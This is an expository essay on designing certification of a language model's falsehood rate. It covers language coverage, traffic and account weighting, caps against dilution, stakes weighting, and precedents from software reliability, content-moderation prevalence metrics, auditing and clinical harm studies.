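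A weak grader can make a model look more accurate in a language than it is. Suppose 10% of answers are false in both English and Romanian, and the grader catches 90% of the false answers in English but only half in Romanian. If it never marks a true answer as false, the measured error rate is 9% in English and 5% in Romanian. To correct for this, the certifier needs human grades for a random sample of answers in every language it covers. If each answer takes ten minutes to grade, 500 answers take one person about 83 hours. That is feasible even for Maltese, if the certifier can find two or three qualified people who don't work for the developer.

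### Ways to cover languages

A certifier can combine several of the following designs.

| Design | What a reader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rate for each language | How often answers to prompts in Spanish are false | Combines Madrid, Mexico City and Texas |
| A rate for each market | How often answers to users in the United States are false | Conceals Spanish speakers there |
| A rate for each group of languages | How often answers in, say, the Germanic languages are false | Members of a group can differ greatly |
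| One rate with a list of covered languages | Whether the rate includes their language at all | The developer may leave out its worst languages |
| A common floor | That no covered language is worse than a stated limit | Doesn't show how much better each one is |

Grouping languages reduces the number of graded answers needed, but it is hard to find groups whose languages have similar falsehood rates. Grouping by family doesn't ensure this, since Icelandic and English are both Germanic and Thoresen and Smart found clear differences between them. Grouping by size may not work either. Islam and colleagues found no relation between a language's falsehood rate and its amount of online text, so a group of "small languages" could average a low rate with a very high one.

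For a large chat product, the certifier should probably start with a rate for each major language, because users know which language they write in. When several large markets share a language, the certifier should also split questions about law, tax, health services and other local matters by the country they concern. A rate for a single market makes more sense for a national regulator, or for an operator whose customers nearly all live under the same law, such as a Mexican bank.

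For languages too small to measure a falsehood rate precisely, a certifier can still set a maximum rate, which takes far fewer graded answers to check. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 7,300 answers. Showing that the rate is below 10% may take only 200. If 10 of those are false, the true rate is very probably under 9%. Collecting 200 answers might take months in a language with little traffic, and the certifier should then state that the language is not yet covered rather than use a rate from neighbouring languages.

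Every certificate should list the languages it covers and the share of use in other languages. The developer shouldn't be free to choose the list. If the developer translates its menus into Yoruba, advertises in Yoruba or lists Yoruba as a supported language, the certificate should cover Yoruba or carry a prominent notice that it doesn't. The European Commission's draft test for excluded uses takes the same approach.

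A floor could also lead a developer to withdraw support for a language instead of improving it. The model might decline questions in Yoruba or answer them in English. The measured falsehood rate would then fall, but Yoruba speakers would lose a service that was right most of the time. The certifier should therefore publish, for each language, how often the model declines and how often it replies in a language the user didn't choose.

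## Weighting by traffic volume

Once a certifier has chosen which surfaces and languages belong in the population, it has to decide how much each one counts. Volume weighting counts each in proportion to its use. The result is the chance that an answer drawn at random from all use is false, which is 3.75% in the four-segment example.

An assessor can estimate this rate without calculating weights by drawing a uniform sample, in which every answer has the same chance of selection. The segments then appear in roughly their true proportions. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 2,750 answers from English chat, 1,000 from chat in other languages, 1,000 from the API and 250 from enterprise operators. About 188 of the 5,000, or 3.75%, would be false. Sampling an equal number of answers from each segment would give the plain average of 4%, so the assessor would have to reweight the segment results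 by traffic.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers worked out this approach decades ago, because a program that fails on only a few inputs may fail often or almost never, depending on who uses it. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories did much of the work. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined a program's operational profile as its inputs and their relative frequencies. In a telephone example, Musa (1999) gave fax calls a probability of 15%. If the software failed on 1% of fax calls and on nothing else, it would fail on 0.15% of all calls. In an office where 60% of calls were faxes, it would fail on 0.6%.

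Musa and Ackerman's testers choose test cases in proportion to the profile and continue testing until the results show, with the desired confidence, that failures are rare enough. When a customer tests a supplier's software before accepting it, the two sides first agree on the profile. In one example, the limit is 0.1 failures per hour of processor time. Failures after 8 and 16 hours don't justify a decision either way, but if the third comes only after 62 hours, the customer accepts the software. A certifier and a developer could likewise agree on the usage mix before anyone grades an answer.

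Testers often skip repeated inputs to find faults faster. In one project that Musa and Ackerman describe, this doubled the failure rate, so they halved the test result to predict the rate in the field. An assessor who removes duplicate requests from a sample changes the failure rate in a similar way. If 100,000 people ask the same question and all get a false answer, a volume-weighted rate should count all 100,000 answers.

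Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993), in *Planning and Certifying Software*, used the idea for certification. They defined reliability as the probability that software correctly handles one randomly chosen use. To claim a reliability of at least r with confidence c, a tester who sees no failures needs at least

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln r

random uses. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, n is 299. Poore and colleagues name two sources of error in such a claim, sampling error and error in the assumed distribution of use. More tests reduce only the first.

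Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, note that the user may be another piece of software, and that one system may need several usage models if people use it in different environments. Both points apply to a language model with an API. Poore and Trammell recommend equal probabilities as the neutral choice when nobody knows how often each kind of use occurs. For the four segments, this would give the plain average of 4%. Equal weighting is reasonable before release but hard to defend once the developer has traffic counts. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply operational profiles to language models.

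### Claims, answers, tokens and people

Traffic volume has to be measured in some unit. Poore and colleagues let a use be defined as a keystroke, a work session, a transaction or a completed telephone call, whichever suits the software. Musa and Ackerman measured use in execution time.

OpenAI's test of GPT-5 on representative ChatGPT prompts shows how the choice can reverse a comparison. OpenAI calculated the share of factual claims that contained a minor or major error, and also the share of answers that contained at least one major error. OpenAI published these figures for four models, all with browsing on:

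| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

o3 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when counted by claim, but slightly less accurate when counted by answer. Both differences are small and either may be due to chance, but answer length probably contributed. If OpenAI pooled all the claims, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer, of which 1.12 were wrong, and GPT-4o made about 7.8, of which 1.01 were wrong. o3's answers therefore contained more wrong claims on average, even though each claim was slightly more likely to be right.

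The two measures also treat severity differently, since only the first counts minor errors. Perhaps a larger share of o3's errors were major. OpenAI's figures aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from the one based on length.

They also don't show how errors were distributed across answers. If errors occurred independently and every answer had the average number of claims, about 70% of o3's answers would have contained at least one error, but only 22% contained a major one. Either most errors were minor or they were concentrated in a minority of answers, and the difference would matter to users.

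The ratio between the answer-level and claim-level figures also varies by model. For o3, the answer-level figure is 1.7 times the claim-level figure, while for gpt-5-thinking the two are almost equal. A certifier therefore has to grade the unit it reports. If it reports both, it should use the same severity threshold for each.

A certifier that grades whole answers must still choose what to draw at random. It could draw answers directly, or draw a conversation or an account and then take one answer from it. Drawing by tokens makes an answer's chance of selection proportional to its length. A certifier may favor this method because developers already count tokens for billing.

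The results can be far apart. Suppose, in the four-segment example, that:

- API answers are three times as long as the others
- an API conversation has one answer, and every other conversation has five
- 70% of accounts use English chat, 28% use chat in other languages, 1% use the API and 1% belong to enterprise operators

Assume also that error rates don't vary within a segment.

| What the assessor draws at random | API's weight | Share of answers found false |
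|---|---|---|
| An answer | 20% | 3.75% |
| A token, then the answer containing it | 43% | 5.0% |
| A conversation, then one of its answers | 56% | 5.6% |
| An account, then one of its answers | 1% | 2.9% |

The choice of row alone can nearly halve the published rate. For a chat app, drawing answers directly is the best default, because answers are what people read and may act on.

### One program and a thousand people

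Accounts can differ in traffic volume much more than segments do. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model ten questions, and 2% of the answers are false. One automated client sends 90,000 requests, and 10% of those answers are false. The people receive 200 false answers and the client receives 9,000, so 9.2% of all answers are false. If every account counts equally, the rate is about 2%.

The gap between the two has a simple form. Let n be the number of answers an account receives and p the share of them that are false. Then

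rate per answer − rate per account = Cov(n, p) ÷ mean(n)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if heavy users tend to get worse answers. In this example the gap is 7.2 percentage points. If the program had a 2% error rate like everyone else, the gap would be zero, even though one client sent 90% of the traffic. Unequal use matters only when heavy and light users get answers of different quality.

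Someone choosing a chat app would learn more from the 2%, which is close to what an ordinary user gets, but estimating how many falsehoods the model produces requires the 9.2%. Neither figure reflects how many people read the output. The program's output might be product descriptions that a million shoppers read, or test results that nobody opens.

Economists face almost the same choice when they measure inflation. *Whose Inflation*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Ley, credits Prais with showing that a standard consumer price index is an average of households' own indices, weighted by how much each household spends. A household that spends five times as much as another therefore counts five times as much. Economists call such an index "plutocratic", and one that counts every household equally "democratic".

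Econbrowser's *Whos Consumer Price Index* (2021) quotes Ley as saying that the standard consumer price index best fit a household at the 71st percentile of spending in the United Kingdom and at the 75th in the United States in 1990. According to a 1987 study that Ley cites, American inflation from 1972 to 1980 would have been 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year higher if households had been weighted equally.

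Ley breaks this gap down much as the formula above does, into the inequality of spending and the relationship between price changes and what richer households buy. The gap could be far larger for a language model than for prices, because the program in the example sends nine thousand times as many queries as each person, and no household outspends its neighbour by that much.

Statisticians have not settled on one index for every purpose. Martin, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, thinks spending weights may be suitable for tracking the economy as a whole, but treats measuring what consumers experience as a separate purpose. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses spending weights for its main consumer price indices and household weights for its Household Costs Indices. It also compares groups of households, and found that in the year to September 2026 costs rose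 4.1% for social and other renters and 3.8% for outright homeowners. A certifier can likewise calculate both a traffic-weighted and an account-weighted rate from one set of graded answers, if the assessor records how much each account uses the model.

### How platforms measure what people see

Video and social media companies have used volume weighting for years to estimate how much forbidden material people see. YouTube's violative view rate is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Meta's prevalence measure is the equivalent for views of content on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook (2019) compared its approach to air-quality stations, which sample the air to estimate the concentration of pollutants.

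Both companies weight by views, so a video with a million views counts a million times as much as a video with one. Using views as the unit is still a choice. A YouTube view can be any length, so someone who leaves after two seconds counts as much as someone who stays for an hour.

Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that a classifier first scores videos by their risk of breaking the rules. YouTube then divides views into four risk groups and a fifth for unscored videos, samples views at random within each group, and sends the videos to human reviewers. It samples thousands of views a day. To show how this works, Barnett invented a population similar to YouTube's and a sample of 4,000 views:

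| Group | Share of views | Views that break the rules | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 52.5% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 20.7% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 14.6% |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 6.4% |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 5.9% |

The true rate is 0.20%. The sample overrepresents risky videos, so its unweighted violation rate would be about 0.61%. Weighting each group by its share of views brings the estimate back to 0.20%. A uniform sample would need about 6,800 views to be as precise. A certifier could use an automated grader in the same way, sending a larger share of the suspicious answers to human graders and then weighting the results by each group's share of traffic.

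Barnett judged the method statistically sound. He put YouTube's rate for early 2021 at 0.18%, or roughly one view in 550, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. His conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, which appears to be a slip. He worked from documents and interviews and had no access to the underlying data or code. He did not evaluate the classifier in detail or the quality of the human reviews.

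YouTube's population also has gaps. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* says the rate excludes spam and livestreams, except livestreams that have become ordinary videos. The published confidence interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes. Changes to the rules can also affect the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in the rate in 2025 to a stricter policy on online gambling.

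Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) put hate speech at 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. At least two people reviewed each sampled item, and a third broke ties. The sample came from surfaces that together account for more than 90% of views, and it included multiple languages but not all languages.

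A small gap in coverage can matter a lot when the measured rate is so low. If Meta's measurement missed a tenth of views, and hate speech made up 1% of those but 0.03% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 0.13%, over four times the measured rate. The tenth and the 1% are invented figures, but Meta's sample could not rule them out.

Ernst & Young concluded that Meta had designed its controls suitably and calculated the metrics fairly under its own criteria. The firm gave no opinion on whether reviewers had labelled the content correctly, and it did not examine the appendix in which Meta describes its sampling, review process and 90% coverage.

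Labelling can substantially change the result. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said the increase appeared to come from changes to reviewer training and workflows, which an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would not have detected.

Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an earlier assessment with a broader scope. Facebook asked an outside advisory group whether its metrics were accurate and meaningful, and gave the group confidential details of how it sampled and labelled violations.

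These are useful precedents for sampling at scale, but neither Barnett nor Ernst & Young certified the rate in the sense a buyer of a language model would need. Someone certifying a model's falsehood rate has to check the sampling, the weights and the grades, and decide how to weight answers that many people read. In a private chat, counting answers is nearly the same as counting views. But when an operator publishes one answer on a popular website, counting answers gives it a weight of one, while the platforms' method would count every visit.

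### Dilution, padding and heavy users

Easy traffic can lower a volume-weighted rate while the model gets no better at anything difficult. If a developer adds requests that never produce falsehoods, equal to a fraction h of existing traffic, the rate falls from R to

R ÷ (1 + h)

A developer at 3.75% could reach 3% by adding a quarter more traffic, for example by having the model write a title for every conversation or send each user a morning greeting.

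This need not be dishonest. If people want the greeting, a randomly drawn answer really is less likely to be false. But the risk has not changed for someone asking about a tax deadline. Counting only answers with factual claims removes the greetings and most of the titles, but not easy facts such as the number of centimetres in a metre.

Fixed segment shares offer more protection. The certifier sets the shares at, say, 55%, 20%, 20% and 5% before the test and keeps them there. Any new feature gets its own segment, with no weight until the certifier next revises the shares. If someone padded the enterprise segment with millions of requests, its weight would still be 5%.

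This doesn't stop dilution inside a segment. If English chat traffic doubled because people added requests for unit conversions, which the model never got wrong, the segment's error rate would fall from 2% to 1% and the overall rate from 3.75% to 3.2%. The certifier could also fix the shares of broad subjects within each large segment. It should limit the number of divisions, because each one needs enough graded answers to estimate its error rate, and the fixed shares become less realistic as use changes.

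A heavy user can have the same effect as an added feature, or the opposite effect. In some analyses for *PowerBench*, a study of bias in 24 language models, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) weighted each model by its share of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. One model got 40% of the weight, and the weighted panel was equivalent to only 5.3 models. A common formula for such an effective number is 1 ÷ Σw², where the w are the shares. For the program and the thousand people, it gives about 1.2 clients, so the 9.2% mostly reflects one client.

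A cap limits the total weight of any account's answers. With a cap of k, each answer from an account with n answers gets a weight of k ÷ n if n is larger than k, and 1 otherwise. The table applies several caps to the thousand people and the program. The last column replaces the program with one that sends 90,000 trivial requests and never gets a false answer.

| Cap on answers per account | Program's answers 10% false | Program's answers never false |
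|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Every account counts equally | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A cap of 100 nearly eliminates the program's influence, whether it raises or lowers the rate, so a developer couldn't improve its certificate much by running a harmless script. The certifier should set the cap before it sees any grades, since the choice between 100 and 10,000 can nearly triple the rate. It should also apply the cap to each paying customer instead of each account. Otherwise, a cap of 1,000 wouldn't affect a customer with 90 accounts that send 1,000 requests each.

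Caps also affect how the assessor should sample. In a uniform sample of 5,000 answers, about 4,500 would come from the program and 500 from people. The margin of error on the 2% figure for people would be about 1.2 percentage points. Drawing accounts first, then a limited number of answers from each, would spread the grading over many more people.

Weighting all accounts equally goes further than a cap, and it counts someone who tries the app once as much as someone who relies on it every day. Accounts also don't correspond to people, since one person may have three and an enterprise account may serve 10,000 employees. If many people try the model once, get a bad answer and leave, a rate per account will show this better than a rate per answer, but it gives little weight to the people most exposed to the model's errors. For consumer chat, a certifier can reasonably use the uncapped rate per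 answer as the main figure and publish the rate per account beside it. For an API, where one customer can dominate traffic, a capped rate is the better main figure if the certifier also publishes the uncapped rate and the largest customer's share. Without those two figures, the cap in the example would hide 9,000 false answers.

None of these adjustments gives extra weight to rare questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous. Under any of these caps or fixed shares, if one account asks about a lethal dose and a football score, a false answer about the dose counts no more than a false answer about the score. Poore and Trammell recommend testing the most-used features most thoroughly when time is short, but add that critical features need special attention even if people seldom use them.

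## Weighting by stakes

If a chat app gives the wrong dose of a drug, its user may end up in hospital, whereas the wrong year for a film may only lose them a point in a quiz. Volume weighting counts both errors equally, so the more common question largely determines the falsehood rate. Suppose people ask about films 100 times as often as they ask about doses. A model that gets 1% of film questions and 10% of dose questions wrong has a falsehood rate of 1.1%, while a model that gets 2% of film questions wrong and every dose right has a rate of 2.0%. A volume-weighted certificate would favour the first model despite its dose errors.

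Stakes weighting weights each answer in proportion to the harm it would do if it were false. This differs from the exponent that Evans and colleagues proposed, which gives more weight to claims that are further from the truth. A film's release date given fifty years off is far from the truth but harmless, while a dose only slightly too high could be dangerous for a small child.

The stakes-weighted rate is

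Rₛ = Σ wᵢ sᵢ pᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ sᵢ

where wᵢ is segment i's share of answers, pᵢ is its falsehood rate and sᵢ is the harm of a falsehood there. Only the ratios between the stakes matter, since doubling every sᵢ leaves the result unchanged. If all the stakes are equal, the formula gives the volume-weighted rate.

Suppose the enterprise operators in the four-segment example are banks and clinics, and the assessor counts each of their answers 20 times. Call the model in that example Model A, and compare it with Model B, which has the same traffic.

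| Segment | Share (w) | Stakes (s) | w × s | Model A false | Model B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English consumer chat | 55% | 1 | 0.55 | 2% | 1.5% |
| Consumer chat in other languages | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 5% | 4% |
| API without search | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 8% | 7.5% |
| Enterprise operators | 5% | 20 | 1.00 | 1% | 6% |
| Volume-weighted rate | | | | 3.75% | 3.43% |
| Stakes-weighted rate | | | | 2.41% | 4.68% |

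For Model A, the calculation is (0.55 × 2% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.20 × 8% + 1.00 × 1%) ÷ 1.95. The error rate falls from 3.75% to 2.41% because enterprise answers now carry just over half the weight, and Model A is most accurate there. Model B is better in the three segments that make up 95% of traffic, so it has the lower error rate when segments are weighted by volume. Weighting by stakes reverses the ranking because Model B is wrong six times as often as Model A for the banks and clinics.

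The ranking of the two models doesn't depend on the exact weight of 20. They tie when an enterprise answer counts 2.3 times as much as any other, and Model A wins at any higher weight. A certifier who only wants to rank them could therefore defend the result without deciding between a weight of 5 and 50. The published rate is much more sensitive to the weight. Model A's rate is 3.29% if enterprise answers count 5 times as much as others and 1.46% if they count 100 times as much.

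The result also depends on which answers get the extra weight. In the table, a bank's reply about its opening hours counts 20 times, while an answer about a drug dose in the chat app counts once. Suppose instead that 5% of English chat is about health, that 8% of those answers are false, and that the assessor gives the weight of 20 only to health answers. Model A's overall rate then rises to 5.2%. Stakes weighting now makes the model look worse rather than better, although the model and the grader's verdicts are the same.

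Changing the mix of requests can affect comparisons between real models too. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 500 random queries from public chat records, and gpt-oss-120b tied for first place. It led clearly on 143 other sets of 50 queries, each covering one kind of work activity. The lead may be clearer partly because there were many more queries. The sets also represented kinds of work rather than degrees of harm, and a language model judged whether answers were good, which is broader than whether they were true.

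### Ways to set the stakes

An assessor could get the values of s from at least four places.

| Basis | What the assessor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the request | A classifier that recognises medicine, law and so on | The spelling of a drug's name counts as much as its dose |
| Severity of the error found | Graders who can judge consequences | Produces penalty points, not a share of answers |
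| Money at risk | A recorded sum for each answer, such as a loan or a refund | Ignores harm that has no price |
| Expert panel | Several specialists and a common scale | Slow, expensive and open to disagreement |

Weighting requests by subject takes the least work and is probably the only method an assessor could apply to millions of requests. Weighting by the amount of money at stake works well for a narrow product. For example, if a bank's help desk misstates the fee on one customer's $50 transfer and the penalty for repaying another's $200,000 mortgage, the assessor can weight the two errors by those sums, which the bank already has on record.

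Weighting by severity needs a different formula from weighting by subject or by the money involved. Subject and money are known before grading, so true answers carry weight as well as false ones, and the result is a percentage. Only answers with errors have a severity, so the assessor has to add up the penalties and divide by the number of answers or words. For example, if 30 of 1,000 answers contain a minor falsehood at 1 point each and 2 contain a critical one at 25 points each, the total is 80 points, or 0.08 per answer. That figure is an average penalty, not a percentage, and the falsehood rate for the same answers is 3.2%.

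### Translation, audit and Medicare

Translators already score errors by severity. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used framework, a reviewer gives each error in a translation a type, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity. A common scale gives a minor error 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. The reviewer adds up the points and divides by the number of words.

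Suppose one translation of a 1,000-word medicine leaflet has ten minor errors and another has a single critical error, "daily" instead of "weekly". By error count, the first translation is ten times worse. With 1 penalty point for each minor error and 25 for each critical error, the first scores 10 and the second, which is more dangerous, scores 25.

The choice of scale can also change which translation scores better. Researchers at Google have used a version of MQM that deducts only 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error. A translation with twenty such errors would lose 2 points, less than half the 5 points deducted for one major mistranslation. On the common scale, it would lose 20. Google's choice is sensible if readers barely notice commas, but a publisher of contracts might want punctuation to count for more. Buyers of translations often add a rule that one critical error fails the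 whole text, so that good work elsewhere can't make up for it.

Financial auditors weight by money when they draw a sample. In monetary-unit sampling, the unit is a recorded dollar rather than an invoice. An auditor with a ledger of $1 million might pick a random starting point, take every 10,000th dollar, and examine the invoices that contain those 100 dollars. An invoice for $500 has a 5% chance of selection, and any invoice for $10,000 or more is certain to be selected.

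If a sampled dollar comes from a $5,000 invoice that should have been $4,000, the invoice is overstated by 20%. Each sampled dollar represents 10,000 dollars in the ledger, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $2,000. If none of the 100 sampled dollars comes from an overstated invoice, the auditor can be 95% confident that the ledger is overstated by less than about 3%.

A certifier could sample answers the same way, with each answer's chance of selection proportional to its stakes. In the four-segment example, about 513 of every 1,000 graded answers would come from enterprise operators. For Model A, about 24 of the 1,000 would be false, and this unweighted share is the stakes-weighted rate of 2.41%.

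Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding amounts that are too low. An invoice recorded at $100 that should be $10,000 has only a 1% chance of selection, and an invoice missing from the ledger has none. Stakes weights would have the same problem with questions whose stakes are rated too low. A classifier would probably rate a question about how long to boil dried kidney beans as trivial because it is about cooking, but undercooked kidney beans are poisonous. The sample would contain few such questions, and errors in the answers would count for little.

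The American government publishes a dollar-weighted error rate for traditional Medicare, its health insurance for older and disabled people. Reviewers take a random sample of claims, ask hospitals and doctors for the supporting records, and check whether each payment met the rules. The improper payment rate is the share of dollars, rather than claims, paid wrongly. It was 7.66%, or about $31.7 billion, in fiscal year 2024.

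The share of claims that are improper can differ greatly from the share of dollars. Suppose Medicare pays for 990 laboratory tests at $20 each and 10 hospital stays at $20,000 each, and a tenth of the tests but none of the stays break the rules. Then 9.9% of claims are improper but only 0.9% of dollars. A taxpayer who wants to know how much money was paid improperly needs the dollar figure, while someone who wants to know how often laboratories bill wrongly needs the claims figure.

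Dollars are a good weight here because the government is measuring lost money and every claim has a recorded price. But they don't measure harm to patients. Missing paperwork can make the payment for a justified $20,000 operation improper, and that error counts a thousand times as much as paying for a needless $20 test. A language model's errors have no common unit like this, because a wrong dose, a missed court deadline and a bad investment do different kinds of damage.

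### How clinical studies grade harm

Medicine comes closest to having a common scale. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors asked specialists for advice. It lists 4,249 actions that someone might recommend, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. A panel of 29 physicians rated the harm of taking wrong actions and of omitting right ones, using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm.

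Wu and colleagues found that, across 31 models, recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors over the 100 cases and the worst made about 40. Wu and colleagues also combined mild, moderate and severe errors into a single safety score, modelled on an American hospital index that weights events by both volume and harm. The current version weights the three levels 1, 8 and 24, so three moderate errors count as much as one severe error. They chose these weights because this kept the ranking of models stable, which is useful but isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

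Counting severe errors can rank models differently from counting the cases in which they occur. Wu and colleagues included a hypothetical model that recommends only reassurance. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than the worst real models, but they were spread over more cases. As a result, it put patients at risk of severe harm in about 29% of all cases, a higher share than any real model.

Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors in this study, so at most about a quarter could have been falsehoods. This makes a stakes-weighted falsehood rate an unreliable measure of danger. An answer can omit a critical test without making a false statement, and it then adds nothing to the rate, however large its weight.

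*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission on a scale of 0 to 4 and harm from commission (dangerous false advice) on a scale of 0 to 3. It multiplies the omission score by a weight for urgency: 4.0 for emergencies in which minutes count, 3.0 to 3.5 for medication and mental health crises, and 1.0 for control cases in which caution is correct. The study reports that three of its hypotheses hold with and without these weights. A certifier should run the same check, because a conclusion that holds both ways is much harder to dismiss as a product of the weights.

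Experts can also grade individual pieces of advice. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a study of whether models repeat clinicians' mistakes, clinicians rated the harm each wrong next step could do, from none to death. They judged 13 of the 259 steps harmless. Weighting by subject alone would have given these 13 the same weight as the potentially fatal ones, because all of them concerned medical cases.

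Expert ratings are expensive. NOHARM needed 12,747 of them for 100 cases, three for each action. The researchers can reuse these ratings for every new model because the cases stay the same, but a certifier who draws a fresh sample of real answers would need new ones. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) replaces the physicians with a jury of language models that score seven dimensions of harm. This would make a fresh sample affordable, but the certifier would still need physicians to check some of the jury's scores.

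### OpenAI's high-stakes prompts

OpenAI tests high-stakes subjects on a separate test set instead of giving them a larger weight. Its launch announcement for the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. It also reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. According to press reports, OpenAI announced in March that GPT-5.3 Instant had reduced hallucinations on higher-stakes subjects by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it.

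The 52.5% was measured on a narrow population, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes as "difficult medical, legal, and financial prompts". OpenAI chose prompts on which a model is likely to hallucinate and says the results do not reflect how common errors are in production, so the 52.5% doesn't describe the medical questions people ordinarily ask ChatGPT. It also isn't a stakes-weighted rate, because the set leaves out less serious subjects and OpenAI describes no weights for the prompts within it.

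The announcement gives a relative reduction without the underlying rates. A fall from 20% of claims to 9.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to a patient.

Making fewer false claims also doesn't guarantee much better medical help. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, the score rose only from 49.6 to 51.4 between the same two models. Answers earn points for useful content, so a model can avoid falsehoods and still lose points for what it leaves out. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests use different prompts and the high-stakes set includes law and finance.

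Publishing results for ordinary factual prompts beside results for high-stakes ones lets readers see differences that a single weighted figure would hide. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August update to ChatGPT, reports factual error rates on three sets of prompts, including a high-stakes set and one that OpenAI calls representative of ChatGPT conversations that are heavy on facts. The smaller model, Luna, had an error rate over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. The larger model, Sol, had a rate about 60% lower on all three.

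Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant had erred at a rate of 10% everywhere and high-stakes prompts were a tenth of use. If Luna reduced errors by 60% on high-stakes prompts and 30% on the rest, its error rate would be 6.7% by volume, against 4% for Sol. If high-stakes answers counted 20 times as much as others, Luna's rate would be 4.9% and Sol's would still be 4%. A heavy stakes weight would hide most of Luna's disadvantage in everyday use.

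### Objections to a weighted rate

The harm from a falsehood depends on circumstances that often aren't clear from the request. Someone who asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol may be writing a quiz, treating a headache or living with liver disease. A film's release date can matter too, if a lawyer needs it to work out when a copyright expires. The harm also depends on whether the user checks the answer. Wu and colleagues note that people are more likely to accept errors from a model that is usually right, so the harm per falsehood may grow as models improve.

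An assessor who doesn't know each person's situation can still weight by stakes, using an average weight for all dose questions, as long as the model is about equally accurate for everyone who asks them. If it is less accurate for the people with more at stake, the weighted falsehood rate can be far too low. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a dose. A false answer does 1 unit of harm to 990 of them and 500 units to the 10 with liver disease, so the average is about 6 units. If the model misinforms 2% of the 990 and half of the 10, the unweighted falsehood rate is 2.5%, and giving every question a weight of 6 leaves it at 2.5%. With each person's true weight, it would be 42%.

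A certifier could test dose questions in which the user mentions an illness, a pregnancy or a child's age, and publish those results separately, even though it could not know the true weights of 1,000 strangers.

The weights are also value judgments, since someone must decide how many wrong film dates are as bad as one wrong dose. The developer of Model A would argue that enterprise answers deserve a weight of 20, the developer of Model B would argue for 2, and each could hire experts to support its number. They would also argue over definitions, such as whether diet tips count as medicine. Even researchers who study harm categorize it differently. The No-Harm-Jury paper notes that its own dimensions include only three of the seven categories in another project's taxonomy: psychological harm, economic harm and harm to autonomy.

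Volume weighting is partly open to this objection too, because treating every answer as equally important is also a judgment. But an outsider can check a traffic count against the logs, while no record can show that a stakes weight of 20 is correct. A certifier who uses stakes weights should fix them before grading starts, keep developers out of the final decision on them, and publish the rate under several sets of weights. If Model A beats Model B at every weight from 3 to 100, lobbying over the exact weight won't achieve much.

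The hardest objection to answer is that few readers could interpret the result. A volume-weighted rate of 3.75% means that about 1 answer in 27 is false, but a stakes-weighted rate of 2.41% is not the share of false answers that any group of users receives. Model A's stakes-weighted rate is also lower than its volume-weighted rate, although readers may assume from the name that stakes weighting is stricter.

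Very different models can also have the same weighted rate. If Model A's falsehood rate for enterprise operators doubled to 2% while the average for everyone else fell from 3.9% to 2.8%, its stakes-weighted rate would still be about 2.41%. The customers of the banks and clinics, whom the weighting is meant to protect, would receive twice as many falsehoods, and the certificate would show no change.

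### Separate limits for high-stakes subjects

A certifier can protect those customers more directly by publishing the unweighted rate and setting separate limits for a few high-stakes subjects. Suppose the certificate requires a falsehood rate of at most 4% overall and at most 2% for enterprise operators. Model A passes with rates of 3.75% and 1%. Model B has a better overall rate, 3.43%, but fails because 6% of its enterprise answers are false. Making its English chat more accurate won't help it pass unless its answers for the banks and clinics also improve.

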